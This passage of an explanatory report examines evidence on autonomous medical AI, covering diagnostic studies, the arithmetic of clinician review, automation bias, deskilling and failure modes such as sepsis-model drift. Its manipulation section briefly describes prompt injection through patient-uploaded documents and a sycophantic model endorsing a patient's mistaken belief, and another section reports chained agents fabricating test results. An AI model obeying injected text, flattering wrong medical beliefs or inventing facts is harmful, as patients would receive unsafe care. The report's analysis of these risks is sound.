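The AI and the doctor agreed completely in 262 of these cases. Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a sample of the agreements. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the doctors' in 79%. In 111 of the disagreements, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse one came from the doctor in 71 of those cases and from the AI in 40.

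The AI gave no answer in a fifth of cases. This could be an advantage, since it is a form of escalation, but it also means the study compared the AI with doctors only where the AI was confident. Doctors had to handle the other patients too, and nobody knows how the AI's best guess would have compared with theirs. A clinic using such a system would still need doctors for those patients, and those doctors' cases would be harder than average.

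Shahriar also found problems with the ratings. The reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. The first two reviewers disagreed so strongly about more than half of the 199 disputed cases that a third had to review them. If experts differ that much about coughs and urinary infections, a seven-percentage-point gap between the AI and the doctors is weak evidence that either was better.

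### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google and Beth Israel have since tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, but the conversations became too slow, so the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

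A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it. None had to, but physicians spoke up three times. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE when it mistook a past operation for a future one. The first two comments concerned emergencies, where an unsupervised system could do the most damage.

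Each patient's own doctor received the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the medical records to establish a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis among its first seven suggestions for 88 patients, among its first three for 73, and as its first choice for 55.

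A list of seven possible diagnoses can help a doctor who will examine the patient and discard six of them. A system that acts alone has to decide which ones to test for or treat, and AMIE's first choice was right only 56% of the time. The researchers didn't report how often the doctors' first choice was right, so we can't tell whether 56% is a good or a bad result.

For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was only a clinician's best judgement. That clinician had often read AMIE's list, which could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE also did well for the 46 patients with a confirming test, so this influence can't explain the whole result.

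Other physicians compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with the doctors' plans, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but thought the doctors' plans were more practical and better value. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and may also have picked up ideas from AMIE. The study had no group of patients whom doctors treated without AMIE's help, so it can't separate these effects.

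The patients were also easier to treat than a typical clinic's. Staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or could connect only by phone. Even so, two patients turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem that the clinic had not recorded as the reason for the visit. An autonomous system would have to handle such cases without anyone to take over.

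### The insulin trial

Emanuel and Khosla also cite a randomized trial in which software changed patients' insulin doses without a clinician approving each change. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to either usual care or a program on an Amazon smart speaker. Patients told the speaker their morning glucose and how much insulin they had taken, and it told them their next dose.

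Patients who used the software reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of those without it had reached theirs when the trial ended at 56 days. Glucose was under control in 13 of 16 patients with the software and 4 of 16 without it. Mild low glucose was about equally common in the two groups, and nobody had a severe episode.

However, a clinician had chosen each patient's starting dose, target and rules for changing the dose, and the software applied those rules exactly, without making any clinical judgements. Nayak and colleagues state that they did not design it to decide doses independently. The trial took place in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and the software was closer to the formulas that Meehl studied than to an LLM.

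The software probably worked because it adjusted insulin doses more often. It made an average of 7.3 changes per patient in eight weeks, compared with 1.6 under usual care, where patients had to wait for an appointment. That is a good reason to automate frequent, simple adjustments, but it is not evidence that an LLM would choose doses better than a doctor who had time to look at the readings every day.

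A more advanced system also does not always outperform a simple one. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of software that learned from past cases to personalize mealtime insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. In the 33 people analysed, it controlled glucose no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Participants followed 79% of the software's recommendations, compared with 94% of the calculator's, so distrust of the software may have reduced its measured benefit.

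### What nobody has tested

These studies vary both in the age of the system and in who could catch a mistake.

| Study | System | Patients | What happened to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* | AMIE, January 2024 | Actors | Researchers scored it |
| Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues | o1, December 2024 | 76 past emergency patients | Researchers scored it |
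| Nori and colleagues | o3 in 2025; GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in the 2026 version | Published cases | An LLM scored it |
| K Health comparison | K Health's software, published in 2025 | 461 virtual visits | A doctor decided |
| Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues | AMIE on Gemini 2.5, 2025 | 100 clinic patients | One doctor watched and another decided |
| Nayak and colleagues | Fixed rules, 2021–2022 | 32 people with diabetes | The patient changed the dose |

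The insulin trial was the only study here in which the system's output took effect without a clinician reviewing it first, and that system was not an LLM. So none of the LLM studies tested end-to-end automation.

Supporters of autonomy can fairly argue that these results understate what AI can do now. On 70 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 found the diagnosis 72.9% of the time and o1-preview 88.6%, and companies have released several generations of models since. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on Microsoft's test, about the same as o3 alone a year earlier (78.6%), perhaps because both were near the highest score the test allows. We also won't know how patients would fare with a newer model and no clinician until someone tests this.

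### Why a better process may not help patients

Most of these studies measured how well the AI performed a task, such as taking a history or naming a disease. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* argues that this is a familiar mistake. People who try to improve hospitals have long distinguished a hospital's structure (its staff and equipment), its processes (what the staff do) and its outcomes (what happens to patients). Over several decades, they found that some processes improve outcomes, but that hospitals widely adopted others despite weak evidence of benefit.

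His example is a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, published in *Nature Medicine*. An LLM advised the clinicians, who still made the decisions. Their records of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failure, the trial's main outcome, did not improve.

This can happen in several ways. Clinicians may write a better note but prescribe the same drug. Patients may be unable to afford the better drug, or may stop taking it. Many would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Peter Brodeur also pointed out in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that an AI can get the diagnosis right and still do harm, for instance by recommending unnecessary tests.

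A 25% reduction in serious treatment errors can have only a small effect on how many patients recover. Suppose that 1,000 people visit a clinic with an infection and 100 fail to recover. Clinicians gave 20 of those 100 the wrong treatment, and the other 80 had the right treatment but it didn't work. If an AI corrects five of the 20 wrong treatments and all five patients recover, the failure rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. Only a very large trial could distinguish that difference from chance.

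A trial that finds no improvement may therefore have missed a small one, so the Kenyan result doesn't prove that the advice was useless. But it does undermine the assumption that better diagnoses and plans will automatically make patients healthier. For the same reason, Utah's agreement rates can't by themselves show that patients will be healthier.

The insulin trial is more convincing on this point because it measured glucose, which is much closer to what matters to the patient than a rating of the software's advice. An equivalent trial for chest pain or feverish children would count deaths, missed heart attacks and unnecessary admissions. The Kenyan trial measured an outcome, but its clinicians were free to ignore the LLM, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better or worse if the LLM had decided alone.

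## Does a clinician's check make an AI decision safer?

The usual answer to worries about AI working alone is to have a clinician approve its recommendations. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026, The BMJ) points out that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. The recommendation assumes that reviewers remove more mistakes than they add. The JAMA essay on autonomous AI argues that this will soon be false for many tasks.

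### The argument for removing the reviewer

Emanuel and Vinod Khosla wrote the essay with Khosla's son Neal, who runs the virtual primary care company Curai Health, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills. They also argue that in medicine and other fields, when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. They conclude that once AI overtakes physicians at a task, having a physician approve its decisions, or even just supervise it, will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

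The harm comes from physicians overruling the AI's correct answers. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports Emanuel's explanation that the more accurate the AI becomes, the more likely a doctor who changes its answer is to introduce an error instead of fixing one.

The essay compares medicine to chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. But unlike a chess player, who has the same information about the board as the computer, a clinician may know something about the patient that the AI was never given.

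The essay concedes other weaknesses in its case besides its reliance on simulations. A few recent studies still found physicians as good as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. LLMs can also behave unpredictably when testers deliberately try to make them fail. In radiology, according to the essay, people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

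They are less even-handed about old evidence. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their main evidence about human-AI teams is a review of experiments published by June 2023.

Three of the four also have relevant business interests. Neal Khosla's company could benefit from the changes the essay recommends, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both that company and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He also thinks it is entirely possible that doctors who override AI will make outcomes worse. These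 interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong.

### How a check can add errors

Some arithmetic shows when the argument holds. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the AI's correct answers. Then:

*final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f*

The first term is the AI's errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions when the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 50%) and overturns 4% of its correct answers (*f* = 4%).

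| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 7.4% | 74 | 37 | 37 | 74 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 39 | 49 |

The same reviewer cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.6% with the worst AI but raises it from 2% to 4.9% with the best, because the best AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change. The check leaves the error rate unchanged when *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 7.4% here.

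In the interview, Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who caught half of its errors would improve accuracy only if they overturned fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct answers.

The real values of *c* and *f* are hard to measure. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, for instance, doctors disagreed about which renewals to question, so nobody knows how often they stopped a bad renewal (which would raise *c*) or held up a good one (which would raise *f*).

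### When the reviewer catches the lethal errors

The formula counts all errors equally, which is a serious weakness for life-critical decisions. Suppose the AI with a 2% error rate adjusts blood pressure drugs, and two of its 20 errors would each kill a patient by stopping the heart. The reviewer's 10 corrections include both, because the abnormal kidney results stand out. The 39 errors the reviewer adds are all short delays in raising a dose. The review prevents both deaths, even though it raises the number of errors from 20 to 49.

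More generally, the check reduces total harm if the errors it removes are, on average, more than (1 − *e*)*f*/(*ec*) times as bad as the errors it adds. That factor is about 4 for the AI with a 2% error rate and about 80 for the AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A death is far more than 80 times as bad as a short delay, so a reviewer could be worth having even with a very accurate AI. Even if reviewers add errors, as the essay claims, removing the reviewers would not necessarily save lives.

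But reviewers can also introduce fatal errors, for example by cancelling an AI's advice to send someone with chest pain to hospital. A hospital can reduce this risk by letting reviewers add precautions but not cancel warnings. The second read of skin lesions that DERM has marked for discharge works this way.

The value of a clinician's check depends on whether reviewers catch the lethal errors. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, recalls patients in a neurological intensive care unit whose scans and scores had not changed. She sensed that something was wrong and acted, and she believes the outcomes would otherwise have been different. Catches like these would justify many false alarms. However, people tend to remember correct hunches better than wrong ones. Ackerson was also looking at the patient, while someone approving an AI's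 recommendations on a screen may have only the data the AI had.

### Experiments on teams

The essay's main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. At least 20 were medical.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tests comparable. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.5 is five points.

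| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| Same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

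The AI had the same error rate in both tasks, so a hospital can't use that rate alone to decide whether to keep a reviewer. The reviewer's skill at the task matters at least as much. In the bird experiment, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors for the team to reach 90%.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the review in October with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second result comes only from the small minority of comparisons that included AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

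Peng Liu and colleagues found similar results when they reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of these teams did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone.

These reviews support the essay's claim about average accuracy, with some reservations. Choosing the better of two scores partly selects for luck, so the comparison is slightly unfair to teams. Many participants were students or paid online workers, not clinicians. Few experiments like these could measure whether people caught rare, lethal errors.

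The essay also goes beyond this evidence by including clinicians on the loop. In more than 95% of the cases in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. We can infer little from those cases about a clinician who audits a sample of decisions afterwards, because an audit can't spoil a correct decision that has already taken effect.

### Too much trust and too little

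Reviewers can trust the AI too much or too little. Automation bias makes them accept the AI's errors, which lowers *c*, and its correct answers, which lowers *f*. If they approve everything, both are zero and the error rate is the same as the AI's alone. Such a check wastes money and gives false reassurance, but it doesn't make the decisions worse. Algorithm aversion, or too little trust, makes a check harmful because it raises *f*.

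A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, shows how strong automation bias can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

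In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Pathologists who examine bone marrow for cancer face all three conditions, as do many other doctors. Explanations from the AI may not solve the problem. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the law professor Nicholson Price notes that clinicians often fail to spot flawed models even when they have tools meant to expose the flaws.

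There is also plenty of evidence that people trust algorithms too little. The JAMA essay reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 physicians, 65.8% said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's efficacy. This was a forced choice on a questionnaire, so it measures their attitude rather than how often they would overrule a good recommendation.

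An experiment with 227 radiologists comes closer to measuring behaviour. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that, by one standard measure, the AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. But showing them the AI's output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the output too little weight.

Hospital records show that radiologists' trust in AI also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists, who read over 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

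The fall from 30% to 12% may mean that the radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they checked less carefully as the number of scans each of them read nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

The follow-up scans are also ambiguous. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could have dissolved some real clots before the follow-up scan.

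### Loss of skill

A clinician needs skill to catch an AI's errors, and relying on AI may erode that skill (deskilling). The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

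The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the drop. The two groups contained different patients, and the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors' workload or other conditions at the centres may also have changed. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use the software or not, then measure how well they perform without it. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Perhaps they had instead become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out.

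If the effect is real, it supports the essay's argument, because a reviewer who relies on AI every day will become worse at noticing its errors. But it also makes removing clinicians riskier, since fewer people could take over when the AI fails. A hospital could slow this loss of skill by having clinicians regularly decide some cases without AI, though those patients might get worse care if the AI is more accurate.

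### Can better design fix the team?

Critics of the essay can argue that many of these teams failed because researchers designed them badly. The essay cites a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it. The physicians had an ordinary chatbot, and the researchers suggested that many didn't know how to get good answers from it.

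Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a better arrangement in a randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026). They customized GPT-4 to assess a case independently, compare its assessment with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticize both. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Some consulted the AI from the start, while others wrote down their own answers first.

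Doctors who started with the AI scored 85%, and those who consulted it second scored 82%. Doctors with only conventional resources, such as search engines and medical references, scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results, though the paper's abstract gives 90%. It didn't score significantly higher than either group of doctors who used it, but that comparison included only 30 of the AI's answers and could easily have missed a real difference.

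The trial shows that good design can close much of the gap between a team and AI alone, but not that the doctors added anything, since neither team beat the AI. The cases came as complete written descriptions, so the doctors had no chance to notice information the AI lacked.

When the AI gave the second opinion, doctors could change their answers after seeing it. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases, got worse in 12 and stayed the same in 83. So the AI was a useful check on the doctors, but this doesn't show that doctors are a useful check on the AI. This design also had a flaw. The AI was instructed to work independently, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis borrowed from the doctor's answer.

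The order of work may matter more generally. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

Clinicians and AI working together sometimes do better than either alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts for use in end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of the drafts that AI wrote and physicians revised received high ratings for medical validity, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of texts by AI alone. This fits the 2024 review, in which teams did relatively better at creating content than at choosing between options. A physician can improve part of a draft and keep the rest, but must either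 accept or reject a decision to discharge someone.

The most important evidence for human-AI teams comes from breast cancer screening. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) calls better reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and notes that randomized trials support it. One of these, the Swedish MASAI trial, included more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

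Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the control group, with about the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that using AI with fewer readings was not meaningfully worse.

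MASAI is much stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because it followed real women and measured something close to what matters to them. But it had no group in which AI decided alone. It shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it, and the essay already treats radiology as an exception. Other fields can learn from MASAI how to use clinicians' time, since the AI directed the second radiologist to the women most likely to have cancer.

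### Giving people and AI different cases

Role separation means that the AI decides some cases, clinicians decide the others, and nobody routinely reviews the AI's decisions. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose laboratory ran the study of 227 radiologists, proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its assessment only when they were unsure. His team found that AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was not, and that uncertain advice from AI made clinicians perform worse.

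An invented example shows why this can work. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is confident about 800 and gets 1% of them wrong. It gets 15% of the other 200 wrong. Clinicians working alone get 4% of the first group wrong and 8% of the second.

| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 48 |
| AI alone | 38 |
| AI, with a clinician reviewing every case (*c* = 50%, *f* = 4%) | 57 |
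| AI decides the 800, clinicians decide the 200 | 24 |

Splitting cases between the AI and clinicians works best because each case goes to whichever is better at it, and no reviewer overrides the AI's correct answers. It also gives clinicians about five times as long for each case they handle.

There is little direct evidence that dividing a task between people and AI works in practice. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 review assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. On average, those teams did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 update found that teams with some division of labour did better than other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, because the experiments differed in other ways.

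Role separation also depends on the AI detecting when it is likely to be wrong. Gitau warns that modern neural networks, the kind of model behind most medical AI, tend to be overconfident. In his example, a model gives a bone marrow cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell, which would count towards a diagnosis of blood cancer, and a 48% chance of being something harmless. If the software reports only "plasma cell", nobody can tell that the two probabilities were almost equal. An AI that is wrong but highly confident won't escalate the case, so no clinician will see it.

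The remaining danger is in the eight errors among the 800 cases that the AI decides. The split is clearly best if these are slightly late dose changes, but if they are missed heart attacks, a hospital might reasonably prefer an arrangement with more errors but fewer deaths. It could have clinicians also decide any case in which a mistake could kill, however confident the AI is. But this would save little work in an emergency department, where many cases are that serious.

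### Approval without time or information

Many clinicians who approve AI decisions will not have the conditions that helped the better teams succeed. Toro-Tobon describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor is right, following the AI means a needless biopsy. But overruling the AI takes extra time to document and explain, and the doctor could be blamed if the AI is right. The doctor therefore has a reason to go along with the AI even after making an independent judgement.

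A doctor who has never seen the patient is in a weaker position to check the AI's decision. Someone with an hour to approve 120 prescription renewals has 30 seconds for each. That might be enough to notice a dose ten times too high, but not to open the patient's record and find last month's kidney results. More time would not help a reviewer who can see only the answers to the AI's questions. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that assistive AI may place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, who must know when to defer to it and when to override it.

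Price would give reviewers a limited, clearly defined job, along with training and support. In the long run, he wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its decisions once it is in use. This seems better than assuming that a clinician's signature makes a decision safe. A hospital that wants to rely on reviewers can test them by slipping cases with known answers into their queue, including some with lethal errors. If the reviewers approve most of the lethal errors, the hospital should judge the AI as though nobody were checking it.

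## What can go wrong without a clinician, and how much testing would reveal it?

Much of what researchers know about how medical AI fails comes from software that only advised clinicians. Staff were there to notice its errors, and usually to treat the patient anyway. With end-to-end automation, the same failures would reach the patient unless someone had found them beforehand.

### Patients unlike the training data

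Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each hospital patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

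The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a test of Epic's sepsis model on more than 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. Researchers measured the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing at random would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model gave no alert in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%. It sent alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

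Unfamiliar patients were part of the problem, but Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, mainly blames the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician ordered antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

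The model also did badly with a very different group of patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor. In the six hours after an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7%. Over the whole hospital stay it was about 41%, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. The researchers suspect that the different patient population contributed, but they didn't separate its effect from that of other changes, such as a new definition of sepsis.

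The Houston study counted 5,433 patients as having sepsis. Doctors had ordered antibiotics for all of them, because the study's definition of sepsis required it. If the model alone had decided who got antibiotics, 3,180 of these patients would have gone without. The definition also makes doctors look better at recognizing sepsis, because it excludes any patient whose sepsis they never suspected.

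The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted it to its own patients. On the measure where the first version got 63% at Michigan, the second got between 82% and 92%. But the threshold score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

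### Missing, false and invented information

The second version needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour at the hospital. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour, before a blood count was available. Software that needs the blood count will do nothing until the result arrives, whereas a nurse can see that such a patient is gravely ill and call for help.

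Software that gives a risk score despite missing tests could do more harm than software that gives no score. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* warns that a model may report a low risk simply because nobody has ordered many tests. The low score then reassures the clinician, who delays the tests that would have revealed the danger. If the software also decided which tests to order, no clinician would be there to question the score and order the missing tests.

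A system can also make the right diagnosis but lack information showing that the usual treatment would be dangerous for that patient. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm that recommends fluids for a patient with sepsis but has no information about his kidney failure, so the fluids could kill him.

False information can come from a patient who misremembers a dose, from an outdated record, or from the AI, as when AMIE mistook a past operation for a future one.

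LLMs can also invent facts. An LLM writes by predicting plausible text, so it can produce a nonexistent test result as fluently as a real one. The problem can get worse when several LLMs work in sequence. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of medical AI agents that rarely invented anything when tested separately. When researchers connected them, the fabrication rate approached 14%, because one agent's error forced the next to make something up.

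End-to-end automation can carry an error from one step to the next because each step's output becomes the next step's input. If the interviewing step reports a normal potassium level that nobody measured, the prescribing step may treat it as fact. A clinician who opened the record would find no such result. Ordinary software could also catch the error by comparing each test result with the laboratory's database, but it couldn't check a symptom that only the patient knows about.

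### Drift

Software can pass a test and later become less accurate, which researchers call drift. One cause is an update to the AI. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making*, a study of thyroid cancer, compared chatbots' answers to 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines, but others were further away.

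Updates may not explain all of these changes, because an LLM can give different answers to the same case. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) therefore suggests that researchers use a single version throughout a test and run each case several times. Their results may still not apply to the version a clinic uses. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" has referred to a series of versions that behaved quite differently.

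An AI's performance can also change when a hospital updates the software on other equipment. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) tested a commercial AI that decides which women to recall for more tests after breast screening. When the clinic upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the AI's recall rate roughly tripled. At its original threshold, the AI would have recalled nearly half of the women. Adjusting the threshold reduced that to 13%, still above the 5% whom the service actually recalled.

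Patients and their care may also change while the software stays the same. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss about one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in the earlier period.

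Staff would soon notice an AI that recalled half of all women. One more missed case among 11 is much harder to notice, especially if each doctor sees only a few patients with sepsis. Checking individual cases is therefore a poor safeguard against slow drift, so a hospital also needs somebody to track the totals.

Developers can look for drift before they release an update. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for testing LLM systems, suggests running the old and new versions on the same set of cases and measuring how often they choose different outcomes:

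*drift = share of cases in which the old and new versions choose a different outcome*

The possible outcomes might be to answer, decline, escalate or act. If the two versions differ on 30 of 1,000 cases, the drift is 3%, and a clinician can look at those 30. But the measure misses changes within an outcome, such as when both versions prescribe a drug but the new one prescribes ten times the dose. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct.

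### Manipulation

Someone may also deliberately mislead the system. A patient who wants a particular drug can lie to a doctor, but can try dozens of stories on a chatbot without anyone becoming suspicious. A document that a patient uploads might contain text that the LLM follows as an instruction. The outside security test of Utah's Doctronic system found potential weaknesses that hostile users might exploit.

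Patients could manipulate some LLMs without meaning to. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively agreeable in its chat product for a time, and warns that such a model might endorse a user's mistaken medical ideas. For example, if a patient believed that his chest pain was indigestion, the model might agree.

### One mistake repeated everywhere

A physician's mistake harms that physician's patients, while a model's mistake repeats wherever the model runs. This is called correlated error.

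Suppose 1,000 doctors each see ten patients a year with an unusual kind of heart attack, and 5% of the doctors don't recognize it. Those doctors will miss 500 of the 10,000 heart attacks. Now suppose one AI replaces all the doctors and has a 5% chance of being unable to recognize this kind of heart attack. The expected number of missed cases is still 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. A health system that has to cope with the worst case would therefore prefer the doctors.

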